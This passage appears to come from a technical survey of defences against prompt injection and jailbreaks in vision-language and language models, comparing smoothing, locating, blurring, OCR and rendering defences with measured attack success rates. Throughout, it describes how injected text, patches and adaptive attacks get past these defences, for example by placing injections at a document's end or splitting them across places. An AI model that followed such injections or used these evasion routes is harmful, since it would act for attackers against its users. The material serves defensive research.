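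Another option is to look for agreement without deciding which answers are harmful. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a family of defences that compare the responses to altered copies and treat inconsistency as a sign of attack. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* uses a language model to group responses with the same meaning, then returns one from the largest group. This needs no target, but it can divide the safe responses among several groups. If four of ten copies give the attacker's answer and the other six split into groups of three, two and one, the attacker's answer wins even though most copies gave safe responses.

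The method's certificate applies when one group clearly holds more than half of the copies. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and p a lower bound on the winning group's share, it holds for changes of total size up to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The experiments used σ = 0.5 and up to 10,000 copies. If all 10,000 agreed, R would be about 1.6 at the 99.9% confidence level they chose. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.73. The certificate therefore can't cover an attacker who may set even one pixel freely, let alone a patch.

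It also takes a lot of compute. On four A100s, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38 seconds. The 100 copies gave roughly 60% of the radius obtained with 1,000. Sun and colleagues contrast SmoothVLM's 10 to 20 copies with the 100,000 of classic randomised smoothing, but the classic method uses many of its copies to estimate p with high confidence, which SmoothVLM does not do.

### A guarantee that depends on the attacks tried

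Sun and colleagues call SmoothVLM certifiable, and the mathematics of the vote is sound if patches are as fragile as they assume. But that fragility was measured on two attacks. The proof holds only for patches that fail after losing a share t of their pixels, and an attacker may be able to make a patch that tolerates a larger loss. A proof based on covering masks doesn't have this limit, because it holds for anything the attacker writes inside the region.

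The same assumption has already failed a closer test in text. Robey and colleagues' guarantee requires an attack to fail every time someone changes at least k characters of its string. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how the ASR of GCG and of PAIR, which writes readable jailbreaks, changed with the number of altered characters on Llama 2 and Vicuna. It declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. For one set of results, in which they altered an unbroken run of characters, their fitted curve is

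$$\text{ASR}(k) = 0.165\,e^{-0.112k} + 0.043$$

At k = 10 this gives about 9.7%. Because of the constant at the end, the fitted ASR never falls below 4.3%, however many characters change.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the strict assumption with one that lets a fraction ε of attacks survive. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered changes, they calculate that altering six characters is enough to keep ε at 5%, and they note that PAIR would need more. The looser assumption describes the measured attacks more accurately, but the defender still has to estimate k and ε from existing attacks, so the result is of little use for predicting how the defence will handle new ones. Their threat model also excludes attackers who adapt to the altered copies.

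### Whether readable text survives

Random masking can remove enough pixels to disrupt an optimised patch, which depends on exact pixel values, and still leave a photograph or a printed word recognisable. An injection written in plain words stays readable for the same reason, and masking heavy enough to make it illegible would probably also make the delivery schedule beside it illegible.

A vertical letter stroke two pixels wide and twelve high has 24 pixels. At q = 20%, masking changes about five of them, and the chance that it changes half or more is about one in 1,000. SmoothVLM sets masked pixels to zero, which is black when colour values run from 0 to 1, so black text on a white page stays intact and the background gains black specks.

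Whether a VLM can read through the specks is an empirical question, and Sun and colleagues tested only optimised patches. The closest evidence comes from image noise. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, drew 1,000 jailbreak prompts as black text on white and measured how often four VLMs complied. Adding Gaussian noise made little difference:

| Model | No noise | Gaussian noise |
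|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 43.4% | 41.8% |

Balakrishnan and colleagues don't report how strong the noise was. Gaussian noise also changes every pixel slightly, while masking removes some pixels completely.

Impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, is more like masking. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) included it among 18 kinds of image damage in a pilot study of six VLMs, including GPT-5.2, on 100 questions about text in images. It lowered accuracy by 14% relative to clean images, compared with 46% for pixelation and 45% for glass blur, which displaces pixels locally. They matched the kinds of damage by how different the image looked, not by the share of pixels affected, so the 14% may come from much lighter damage than masking at q = 20%.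 The questions were also ordinary reading tasks. The results suggest that models can read through scattered damage, which helps the user and the attacker equally.

Readable text can also survive heavier distortion. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack whose words still worked after being printed and photographed.

Text jailbreaks show a similar contrast between optimised strings and readable prompts. SmoothLLM cut GCG's ASR to below 1%, but only halved PAIR's on Vicuna and GPT-4. On GPT-3.5 it cut PAIR's ASR by a factor of 29, so readability does not always protect an attack. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character-level changes as only moderately effective against readable prompts and harmful to ordinary performance.

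Evidence on SmoothVLM with newer models appears to be scarce. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its defence against general prompt injection with two methods other than SmoothVLM. Tests of undefended models suggest that the kinds of attack Sun and colleagues used to make their patches now pose less of a threat. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), ten VLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused on average 98.8% of Visual Adversarial Examples and 91.1% of Jailbreak in Pieces attacks. They refused only 63.1% of attacks by FigStep, which writes the harmful request into the image as readable text, and Qwen2-VL-72B refused only 22.5%. Optimised images often work best on the model they were made for, so the high refusal rates for the first two attacks may partly reflect poor transfer. Rendered text does not need to be tailored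 to a model.

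## Locating the injected part and removing only that

Random masking damages the whole picture because the defender doesn't know where the injection is. A defence that could find the injection could delete all of it, including readable words, and leave the delivery schedule intact. It would also take little compute, because the model would answer only one cleaned version of the input.

Such a defence replaces the list of masks with a single mask, which a locating program L computes from the input it receives. If the attacker has written in region Ω and x′ is the resulting input, the mask covers the injection when

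$$\Omega \subseteq L(x')$$

A locator excludes no position, size or number of pieces in advance. But the attacker wrote part of x′, and so has some influence over where the mask goes. One can check on paper whether a fixed list covers a region, but how often a locator is right has to be measured, and the result is shown only for the attacks tested.

### Classifying a document sentence by sentence

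One way to locate an injection is to train a classifier on documents with and without injections, then run it on each sentence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, with injections at the start, middle and end of a text. They inserted phishing, advertising or propaganda instructions into 900 passages from each of two question-answering collections, SQuAD and the less fluent TriviaQA. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained a telltale string, such as the attacker's link.

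The classifier first has to notice that a passage contains an injection at all. For plain injections, with no extra wording to make them more persuasive, detection rates on SQuAD depended heavily on position:

| Detector | Start | Middle | End | Clean passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted to detect | 33.8% | 49.9% | 92.6% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2 7B, prompted to detect | 11.6% | 15.1% | 39.3% | 0.7% |
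| Prompt-Guard | 90.8% | 97.3% | 83.4% | 0% |
| DeBERTa, trained on all three positions | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 0% |

Llama 3 found most of the injections at the end, where they also did the most harm. With no defence, the model followed 47% of plain injections at the end of TriviaQA passages and 4% of those at the start. Prompt-Guard, a small detector from Meta, did worst at the end, where it detected only 69% of injections on TriviaQA.

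Chen and colleagues trained the DeBERTa detector on clean passages and passages with injections at all three positions (start, middle and end). To test whether mixing positions mattered, they also trained detectors on injections at a single position and scored each by its worst result across five types of attack. These detectors did well at the position they were trained on and much worse elsewhere, particularly those trained only on the start or only on the end. Training only on the middle generalised better to the other positions, but Chen and colleagues still conclude that the training data should include every position.

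The mixed training carried over to TriviaQA, where DeBERTa found at least 92% of each type of attack at each position. However, it flagged 12.4% of the clean TriviaQA passages, compared with none of the clean SQuAD passages.

Chen and colleagues compared two methods for removing an injection from a passage that a detector has flagged. The first splits the passage into sentences and deletes those that a classifier labels as injected. The second uses a model trained to copy out the injected instruction, then deletes from the passage the longest string that also appears in the copy.

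They count an instruction as removed if it no longer appears in full, so deleting one word would be enough. That is much more lenient than the covering condition. The attack success rate (ASR) after removal is more informative. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B and a harder type of attack, which imitates a finished answer before giving its own instruction.

| Defence | Start | Middle | End |
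|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 73.6% | 85.4% |
| Sentence classification | 10.9% | 1.9% | 14.9% |
| Extraction | 19.8% | 40.8% | 2.1% |

Neither method is better at every position. An attacker who knew that the defender used extraction would put the injection in the middle, where 41% of attacks still succeeded, and one who knew that the defender used sentence classification would put it at the end. A defender could perhaps run both in sequence, since sentence classification handles injections in the middle better and extraction handles those at the end better.

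Some of the weakness comes from the training data, which contained only plain injections. Extraction left an ASR of at most 2.1% against those at any position. The choice of classifier also matters. DeBERTa, which produced the sentence-classification results in the table, removed 80% of the harder injections at the start and 98% in the middle. Qwen2-1.5B removed about 97% at all three positions, although it was worse than DeBERTa at classifying whole passages.

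Extraction deletes only one unbroken string, so it leaves at least part of an injection that the attacker has split between two places. Sentence classification can delete any number of sentences, but it judges each one alone, so an instruction spread over several harmless-looking sentences might survive.

False alarms did little damage. Llama 3.1 answered 80.1% of questions correctly with no defence and 80.0% with either method, even though the detector wrongly flagged about one clean passage in eight. Each false alarm removed at most a few sentences, which rarely contained the answer. An assistant that refused to process flagged passages would have failed on all of them.

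### Inviting the model to obey the document

Detectors that work on a short passage can fail on a long document, where the injection is a tiny share of the text. In Chen and colleagues' short passages, Prompt-Guard detected at least 74% of attacks that combine several persuasive wordings. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, tested Prompt-Guard against the same type of attack in long documents, most of them thousands of words, and it detected between 1% and 50%, depending on the task. Two other detectors flagged every document, including the clean ones.

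PISanitizer, their own defence, skips the question of whether the document contains an injection. It tells a model to obey any instruction in the document, then checks which words the model responded to. It does this using attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give Llama 3.1 8B the document and tell it to do whatever the document asks. Let it produce one token.
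2. Record the attention weight between that token and each token of the document.
3. Smooth the weights along the document, find the peaks, and merge peaks fewer than 10 tokens apart into one group.
4. Delete the group with the highest weight if that weight is above 0.01.
5. Repeat until the procedure deletes nothing more, up to five times.

A model computes attention separately in many heads in each of its layers. Writing $a_k^{lh}$ for the weight of document token k in head h of layer l, and H for the number of heads, the method averages over the heads and keeps the highest layer:

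$$s_k = \max_{l} \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_k^{lh}$$

The open invitation in step 1 keeps the user's task from affecting the signal. When Geng and colleagues used the user's question instead, the model also attended to the words that answered it, and the defence deleted them. On one question-answering task, the score on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Grouping neighbouring tokens also helped, because deleting tokens individually above a fixed threshold either removed useful text or let up to 16% of attacks succeed.

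The main tests covered six tasks, such as summarising government reports and completing code, with six types of attack on each. Llama 3.1 8B followed between 27% and 100% of the injections without a defence, and at most 4% with PISanitizer. The defence removed an average of 0.81 tokens from clean documents, without affecting the scores, and took about 1.8 seconds per document on an H100 graphics processor. The results were similar when larger models answered from the cleaned text. GPT-4.1, for instance, followed 73% of the injections in code files before cleaning and none afterwards.

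The deletions were less exact than these results suggest. On average, PISanitizer removed 90% of the injected tokens, and a fifth of the text it removed was not part of an injection. In code files it removed 53% of the tokens in plain injections, yet 4% of those attacks succeeded, compared with 33% without the defence. If it had deleted about half the injections completely and missed the rest, roughly 15% should have succeeded. Either it broke many injections into fragments that no longer worked, or most of the ones it missed would have failed anyway.

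The second explanation fits the design's rationale. Geng and colleagues argue that an attacker faces a dilemma, because an injection that makes the model follow it also draws the attention that leads to its detection.

#### Position, number and adaptive attacks

Document length made almost no difference to the attack success rate after cleaning, which was 1% or 2% for documents under 4,000 words, between 4,000 and 8,000, and over 8,000. Geng and colleagues placed each injection at a random point and averaged over all the injections, so their results don't show whether the defence is weaker at some positions or whether long injections are harder to remove than short ones.

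The averages rule out a large blind spot, but not a small one. Of 600 attacks of the combined type, two succeeded after cleaning, compared with about 74% without a defence. If PISanitizer missed every injection in the last 5% of a document, it would have missed about 30 of the 600, and we would expect about 22 of those to succeed. But if it missed only those in the last 0.5%, which is 20 tokens of a 4,000-token document, it would have missed about three, and two successes would be normal. An attacker who can append a line to a document would care about those last tokens, since injections near the end usually work best.

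The defence deletes one group per pass and stops after five passes, so at least one of six well-separated injections would remain even if the locator made no mistakes. Geng and colleagues tested three copies of an injection at random positions. The attack succeeded 82% of the time without the defence and 4% with it. Raising the limit would be easy, though each extra pass takes more time.

Geng and colleagues also tried five other adaptive attacks. Three changed the wording or spacing of the injection to escape the cleaning step, and two used optimisation to lower its attention. None succeeded more than 4% of the time. Even with no defence, the first three succeeded only 35% to 40% of the time, compared with 66% for the standard attack, which supports the claim that changing an injection to evade the defence makes it less effective. The results for the optimised attacks are harder to interpret,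 because a better optimiser might succeed. Geng and colleagues report that it was difficult to optimise an injection to be both effective and inconspicuous within 500 steps.

#### Text that is not an instruction, and instructions that are not attacks

PISanitizer looks for text that the model follows as an instruction, so it misses text that only misinforms. For example, a message saying that a Thursday delivery is on Friday contains no instruction. In one test, the attacker injected both an instruction and some data for the model to apply it to. PISanitizer cut the ASR from 75% to zero, but the leftover data still lowered the model's score on the user's task to 0.67, from 0.76 without an attack.

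The defence also can't distinguish malicious instructions from ones the user needs. On AgentDojo with no attack, cleaning the tool results reduced GPT-4o's task completion from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues examined the 13 tasks that the defence had affected and found that 11 depended on an instruction in the data, such as a request to pay a bill into a particular bank account. During attacks, though, the defence raised task completion from 40% to 67% and cut the ASR from 48% to 3%.

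Geng and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work. Image tokens have attention weights too, but the smoothing and grouping steps assume that an injection is one run of neighbouring tokens. A square patch forms one run per row, and on Qwen3-VL's grid the gaps between the rows are usually longer than the 10-token merging distance. The procedure could therefore treat each row as a separate group and use up its passes before it has removed all of a patch six rows high.

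### Reading the signs in a photograph

A defence can find text in a photograph by reading it. Li and colleagues built TaCo-Guard to protect smart glasses from printed instructions. EasyOCR, a text-reading (OCR) program, finds each piece of text in the photograph, and a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction. TaCo-Guard blurs every piece that scores above 0.7, then passes the photograph to the VLM. The blurring removes the text before the encoder can spread its content to neighbouring tokens, and it leaves most ordinary signs readable.

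Li and colleagues tested the defence on 12 VLMs with six attack goals. Without it, at least one attack succeeded in 48 of the 72 model-goal combinations. The defence reduced the ASR to zero in 21 of these 48 and lowered it in 26 others. The table shows a selection, including the weakest results.

| Model and attack goal | No defence | TaCo-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, refuse to describe the scene | 100% | 3.8% |
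| Gemini 3 Flash, describe a person negatively | 92.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, call a hazard safe | 100% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, call a hazard safe | 61.5% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, describe an event negatively | 19.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, describe a person negatively | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Nearly all the values are multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from 26 photographs. If so, successes fell from five to four in the second-to-last row and stayed at two in the last row. These counts are too small to show that the defence fails for those models or goals.

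The results for Qwen3-VL-235B are the best guide to how often the defence leaves a usable injection behind, because without a defence that model followed every injection for three of the goals. With TaCo-Guard, it followed 11 of about 78 (14%). The 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 24%, and could be wider if several photographs show the same scene.

Oddly, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the attacker's answer for six hazard photographs after blurring, while Qwen3-VL-235B did so for only four. If both models received the same blurred photographs, text that survived the blurring probably doesn't explain all six. Sonnet may have misjudged some staircases without being influenced by the text, perhaps because the blur hid part of them.

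#### What the text reader misses

Text that EasyOCR doesn't find never receives a score, so the VLM gets it unchanged. The defence therefore depends on EasyOCR reading everything that the VLM can read. Li and colleagues ran the test on bright photographs taken within 2 metres, which are the easiest to read. Without a defence, Gemini 3 Flash followed some injections from 2.5 metres. If EasyOCR can't read them at that distance, the defence won't protect a wearer standing there. Li and colleagues also don't report defended results for each corner of the frame, so readers can't tell whether the misses cluster near an edge.

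Li and colleagues also made versions of their attacks in Chinese and German, and in fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. An OCR program set up for English would probably misread the Chinese signs, but most current VLMs can read both languages.

The scoring step can fail even when OCR reads all the text correctly. OCR usually returns text in separate pieces, and a piece containing half an instruction may look harmless. A sign that makes a false statement, such as that the floor ahead is flat, contains no instruction and may score low. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their injected texts were fairly explicit and that attackers may learn to make such text look like a natural part of the scene. The scorer is also a language model, so the text on a sign could target it too.

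Li and colleagues expect little loss of utility because the defence blurs only selected regions, but they report no measurements of that loss. This matters for smart glasses because useful signs often give instructions too, such as "Do not enter" or "use the other door", and a wearer with poor sight may depend on the glasses to read them.

A second defence from the same work changes the image tokens instead of the pixels. It compares the tokens of the original photograph with those of TaCo-Guard's blurred version and moves the ones that differ most towards the blurred version. For attacks on exit directions, it cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to 7.6% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 3.8% to zero on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. TaCo-Guard alone produced the same figures, as expected, because where it blurs nothing, the two versions are identical and the second defence makes no changes.

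### Following gradients to an optimised image

An optimised patch or whole-image perturbation contains no readable text, so Zhang and colleagues' Gradient Token Masking looks for the image tokens that most influence the model's answer and sets them to zero.

The method grew out of an experiment with a masking window. Zhang and colleagues slightly changed every pixel of an image to make Qwen2-VL output a fixed string. They then zeroed a short run of consecutive image tokens, measured the attack success rate, and repeated this for every possible starting point. For most starting points, the attack worked as well as before, but the success rate dropped sharply in a few narrow stretches. They report similar patterns for a 100-pixel patch and for an image that jailbreaks the model.

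This result is surprising for whole-image perturbations, because only a mask over the entire picture would cover one, yet removing a small part of the perturbation was enough to stop the attack. As with random masking, the defence works without covering the whole perturbation because the attack is fragile.

#### The score and what it assumes

Trying every window is slow and requires knowing what the attacker wants, so the defence uses a score that it can compute in one pass. Let $e_j$ be image token j, and let $h_1$ be the vector in the model's last layer from which it predicts the first word of its answer. The score is

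$$s_j = \big\| \nabla_{e_j} \|h_1\|_2 \big\|_2$$

The score for token j measures how much the length of $h_1$ would change if that token changed slightly. The defence zeroes the 5% of tokens with the highest scores, and the model answers from the rest. On Zhang and colleagues' hardware, this raised the average response time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their score ranks tokens in almost the same order as the gradient of the attacker's full target text would, even when that text begins with the word the model would have used anyway. Measuring each token's effect on the probability of the first word instead would fail in that case, because the attack hardly affects the first word.

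The proof depends on strong assumptions. One is that $h_1$ must move roughly in its own direction to produce the rest of the attacker's text, which is close to assuming that the score measures the right thing. Another is that the attack changes the image tokens only slightly, though a patch with unlimited pixel values may change them a lot. Even if both hold, the theorem is about how the tokens are ranked and doesn't prove that removing the top 5% stops the attack, so it isn't a certificate.

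In the experiments, the new score did only slightly better. When the attack kept the model's usual first word, 24.55% of attacks succeeded against the defence using the new score, compared with 30.91% using first-word probabilities. The percentages fit about 110 trials, so the difference is seven attacks and could be chance. When the first word differed, 0.91% of attacks succeeded with either score. The 24.55% is the more relevant figure because an attacker who can choose the target text can choose how it begins.

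#### Fixed and moving patches

Zhang and colleagues tested images made with ImgHijack, an attack designed to work with many user prompts. The images were meant to make Qwen2-VL either output a fixed string or leak the user's context. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after masking.

| Change to the image | Fixed string | Leaked context |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, ε = 16 | 100% → 2.73% | 67.27% → 0% |
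| Every pixel, ε = 64 | 100% → 5.45% | 100% → 0% |
| Fixed patch, 80 pixels | 100% → 0% | 98.18% → 0% |
| Fixed patch, 100 pixels | 100% → 0% | 97.27% → 0% |
| Moving patch, 320 pixels | 48.18% → 13.64% | 0% → 0% |
| Moving patch, 400 pixels | 9.09% → 2.73% | 41.82% → 1.82% |

The defence stopped every attack that used a fixed patch. Against moving patches with the fixed-string goal, 28% of the successful attacks still worked after masking at 320 pixels, and 30% at 400 pixels. With the other goal, 4% still worked. Moving the patch is therefore not enough to defeat the defence, and the attacker's goal seems to matter too.

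The moving patches also had 16 times the area of the static ones (320 pixels square against 80), so the comparison can't separate the effect of movement from that of size. Size could matter because the defence can hide only 5% of the image tokens. On Qwen3-VL's grid of 784 tokens, that is 39 tokens, enough for a 6 × 6 square but not a 7 × 7 one. A 320-pixel square exceeds this budget in any square image less than about 1,430 pixels wide. Part of such a patch always remains visible, though the defence doesn't have to hide the whole patch to stop the attack.

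An attacker who knows about the budget could try to make the attack depend on more tokens. If an attack drew equally on 20% of the tokens, the defence could remove at most a quarter of them. Zhang and colleagues formulate three adaptive attacks. One spreads its influence over more tokens, and the other two account for the masking step when building the image.

The defence inspects only image tokens, so it does not protect the text prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested three jailbreaks that alter both the image and the prompt. Masking lowered their success rates from 98% to 25%, from 99% to 10%, and from 31% to 21%. For attacks that altered only the image and aimed at five other goals, including privacy breaches, the average success rate after masking was below 2% on all three models tested. The text part of each jailbreak probably accounts for some of the difference.

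#### The cost of always removing something

PISanitizer and TaCo-Guard remove something only when a score passes a threshold. Gradient Token Masking has no threshold, so it removes the most influential 5% of tokens from every image, including clean ones. The removed tokens are likely to include some that the user's question depends on.

In Zhang and colleagues' appendix, the defence lowers Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual skills, from 62.3 to 56.8, although they write that it causes virtually no loss on that test. On HR-Bench-4K, which asks about tiny objects in very large images, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. They had worried that accuracy would fall most on small objects, because a few tokens might hold all the relevant information, but they take the similar losses on the two tests as evidence against this. Still, losing five or six points on clean images is a serious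 drawback if attacks are rare.

### One mask instead of a list

PatchCleanser can tolerate masks that miss the patch, because another mask in its list will hide it. A defence that locates the injection produces only one cleaned input, and the model answers from that. If the mask is in the wrong place, the whole injection reaches the model and no later step catches the mistake.

In exchange, the defender doesn't have to guess the patch's size or shape in advance, and the model doesn't have to process dozens of copies. This trade is good against attackers who reuse known methods, since all four approaches stopped most of the attacks in their tests, but worse against an attacker who can keep trying. If TaCo-Guard leaves a usable injection 14% of the time and its misses are independent, an attacker who puts up signs in five places has a 53% chance that at least one gets through. The misses are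 probably not independent, because EasyOCR will usually fail again on a sign it has failed to read before. This consistency helps an attacker who can test signs against the same software before putting one up.

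## Processing the whole input, or training the model to ignore the injected region

Blurring an entire screenshot covers any injection in it, because the blur reaches every pixel. A defender who processes the whole input doesn't need a locator or a list of masks, and doesn't have to guess the attack's position, size or number of pieces. But if a sender adds an injected line to a delivery schedule, the schedule is blurred too. The defence helps only if it damages the injection more than it damages what the user needs, and there is little reason to expect that when both are printed words.

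Another way to avoid choosing a region is to leave the content in place and make the model less likely to obey it. A defender can do this by changing the content's form, adjusting the model's internal state as it answers, or training the model further.

### Compression, blurring and transcription

*Repeat-After-Me* tested seven simple defences against rendered text on three commercial models. Each of its 100 tasks pairs a user's question about a document image with an attacker's attempt to trigger a tool call by adding one line of text at the top of the page. The attack succeeds only if the model calls the tool the attacker intended, with exactly the intended arguments.

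| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt: treat image text as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt: call tools only for the user | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Low-quality JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution, then restore it | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Filtered OCR | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Filtered OCR with a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
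| Unfiltered OCR between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The attacker tuned the injected lines against the undefended models, using up to 1,600 queries per task, but did not adapt them to any of the defences. An attacker who did would probably do better.

Even so, no defence brought the ASR close to zero on all three models. Halving the resolution worked best on GPT-5.5, but more than half of the attacks on Gemini still succeeded. In a separate test, *Repeat-After-Me* varied the lettering and found that Gemini usually follows small or faint text, which would explain why it also follows text that a defence has made slightly harder to read. With letters 8 pixels high, the ASR fell from 47% to 5% on GPT-5.5 and to 7% on Opus 4.7, but only from 85% to 76% on Gemini. When the text was almost the same colour as its background, the ASR was zero on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 but 77% on Gemini.

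An attacker who expects the defender to halve the resolution can write larger letters, but a document's owner can't enlarge small print that is already on the page. *Repeat-After-Me* reports only attack success rates for these defences, so how much they hinder legitimate use is unknown.

The OCR defences use a second model, GPT-5-mini, to transcribe the page, and the filtered version leaves out anything that looks like an injection. But the main model receives the original image along with the transcript, so the injection is still in its input even if the filter works perfectly. The added warning tells the model to ignore instructions that appear only in the image. The warning could backfire when the filter misses an injection, because it also describes the transcript as the document's legitimate text.

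The unfiltered version keeps the whole transcript and adds a sentence before and after it saying that the text is untrusted and that the model should not follow instructions inside it. This version had the lowest attack success rate on Gemini and a lower rate than either filtered version on GPT-5.5, which suggests that the warning reduced successful attacks more than the filtering did.

A stricter design, which *Repeat-After-Me* did not test, would discard the image and answer from the transcript alone. That would keep patches and whole-image perturbations away from the main model, though they might still affect the model that writes the transcript. The main model would also lose photographs, charts and probably much of the layout.

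### Noise, image editing and diffusion

Adding random noise to every pixel is a cruder option. *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests it, along with an image editor told to delete any instructions from the picture. The benchmark pairs a question about a picture with a strip of text, attached to one side of the picture, instructing the model to print a random string. The table includes the researchers' own defence, also called ARGUS.

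| Model and defence | Correct answers, clean | Correct answers, attacked | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 49.6% | 30.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, noise | 46.8% | 34.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, image editing | 49.3% | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ARGUS | 49.6% | 46.3% | 0.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, none | 65.5% | 53.1% | 8.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, noise | 42.8% | 39.1% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, image editing | 57.2% | 64.1% | 0.0% |
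| InternVL3.5-8B, ARGUS | 65.3% | 59.7% | 0.0% |

Noise stopped every attack on InternVL3.5, but the model then answered fewer questions correctly than it had under attack with no defence. On clean pictures, noise lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points, a loss that matters even more if attacks are rare.

In video, noise can help the attacker. Lu and colleagues inserted the injected text as a three-second clip. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, noise halved the share of clean questions answered correctly, from 45.6% to 22.5%, while the ASR rose from 15.4% to 17.5%. That rise could be chance, but *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger one on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from 16.3% to 27.7%. Noise probably obscures the details of an ordinary scene more than it obscures a screen of large letters, so less of the other content competes with the injection.

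The image editor did much better. It removed the injected text without being told where it was, and Qwen2-VL then answered almost as many questions correctly as it did on clean pictures. However, the text was in a strip beside the picture, which made it unusually easy to delete cleanly. Editing also added 12.9 seconds per image and nearly ten minutes per video.

After editing, InternVL3.5 answered 64.1% of questions correctly on attacked pictures but only 57.2% on clean ones, possibly because an editor told to delete an injected instruction deletes something else when there isn't one. On a real document, the editor might remove a payment deadline or a safety notice, since these are instructions too.

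Diffusion purification also redraws the whole picture, but it targets small optimised changes instead of words. The defender first mixes the image x with random noise z:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,z$$

$\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases, so a larger t means more noise. A diffusion model, trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, then removes the noise step by step. If the defender chooses t well, the noise hides the attacker's small changes but leaves the main shapes visible, and the diffusion model fills in the detail from what it learned in training.

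Processing the whole input suits whole-image perturbations. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Gradient Token Masking, say such preprocessing defences partly remedy general prompt injection and often require a lot of computation.

Diffusion purification is probably a poor choice for screenshots. Large injected words are among the main shapes in the picture, so they should survive. Small print depends on strokes a pixel or two wide, which the noise can erase. The diffusion model may then draw a sharp, plausible digit that is wrong, and an error like that in an account number is harder to notice than a blur. InternVL3.5's measured accuracy fell after an editing tool redrew clean pictures, though that tool works differently from diffusion purification.

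### Turning untrusted text into a picture

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes Pictionary, a defence for text. The software around the model converts every untrusted document or tool result into an image of black text on a white background, while the user's request and the developer's instructions remain text. Pictionary converts the whole document without deleting or rewriting anything, so it covers an injection at any position in the document.

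The method relies on models being less likely to follow instructions in a picture than typed ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving six VLMs two conflicting harmless instructions, one typed and one in a picture. The models followed the typed instruction 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as often as the other. When given only one instruction, they nearly always followed it in either form, so they could read the text in the picture.

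Zhang and colleagues measured the defence on AgentDojo and on their own benchmark, DirectInject. DirectInject puts an injection in the middle of a user-supplied document and counts any call to the attacker's chosen tool. They first used seven fixed attack wordings. Then, on AgentDojo's banking tasks, they pooled attacks from two automated search methods and from seven human experts, who spent 144 hours looking for working injections. An attack in this pool counts as a success on a task if any of its wordings works. Each cell below gives the ASR for plain text and then for rendered text.

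| Model | DirectInject, fixed | AgentDojo, fixed | Banking tasks, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 0.8% → 0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0% | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0% | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100% → 97.8% |
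| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% → 55.4% | 83.1% → 41.5% | not tested |

The adaptive column is the best guide to protection against a determined attacker, and its results vary widely across models. Rendering cut the ASR by about 90% on Claude Haiku 4.5 but barely changed it on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. On GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the percentages are consistent with a difference of one task out of 42, so they are almost no evidence of a benefit.

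Pictionary also compared well with methods that try to find the injection. Under three further attack wordings on DirectInject, the ASR on GPT-5.4 mini was 82.1% both with no defence and with PromptLocate, which deletes the segments it identifies as contaminated. Pictionary reduced it to 3.6%. Zhang and colleagues did not optimise these attacks against each defence, so the comparison shows only how the defences handle the same fixed wordings.

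#### What rendering costs

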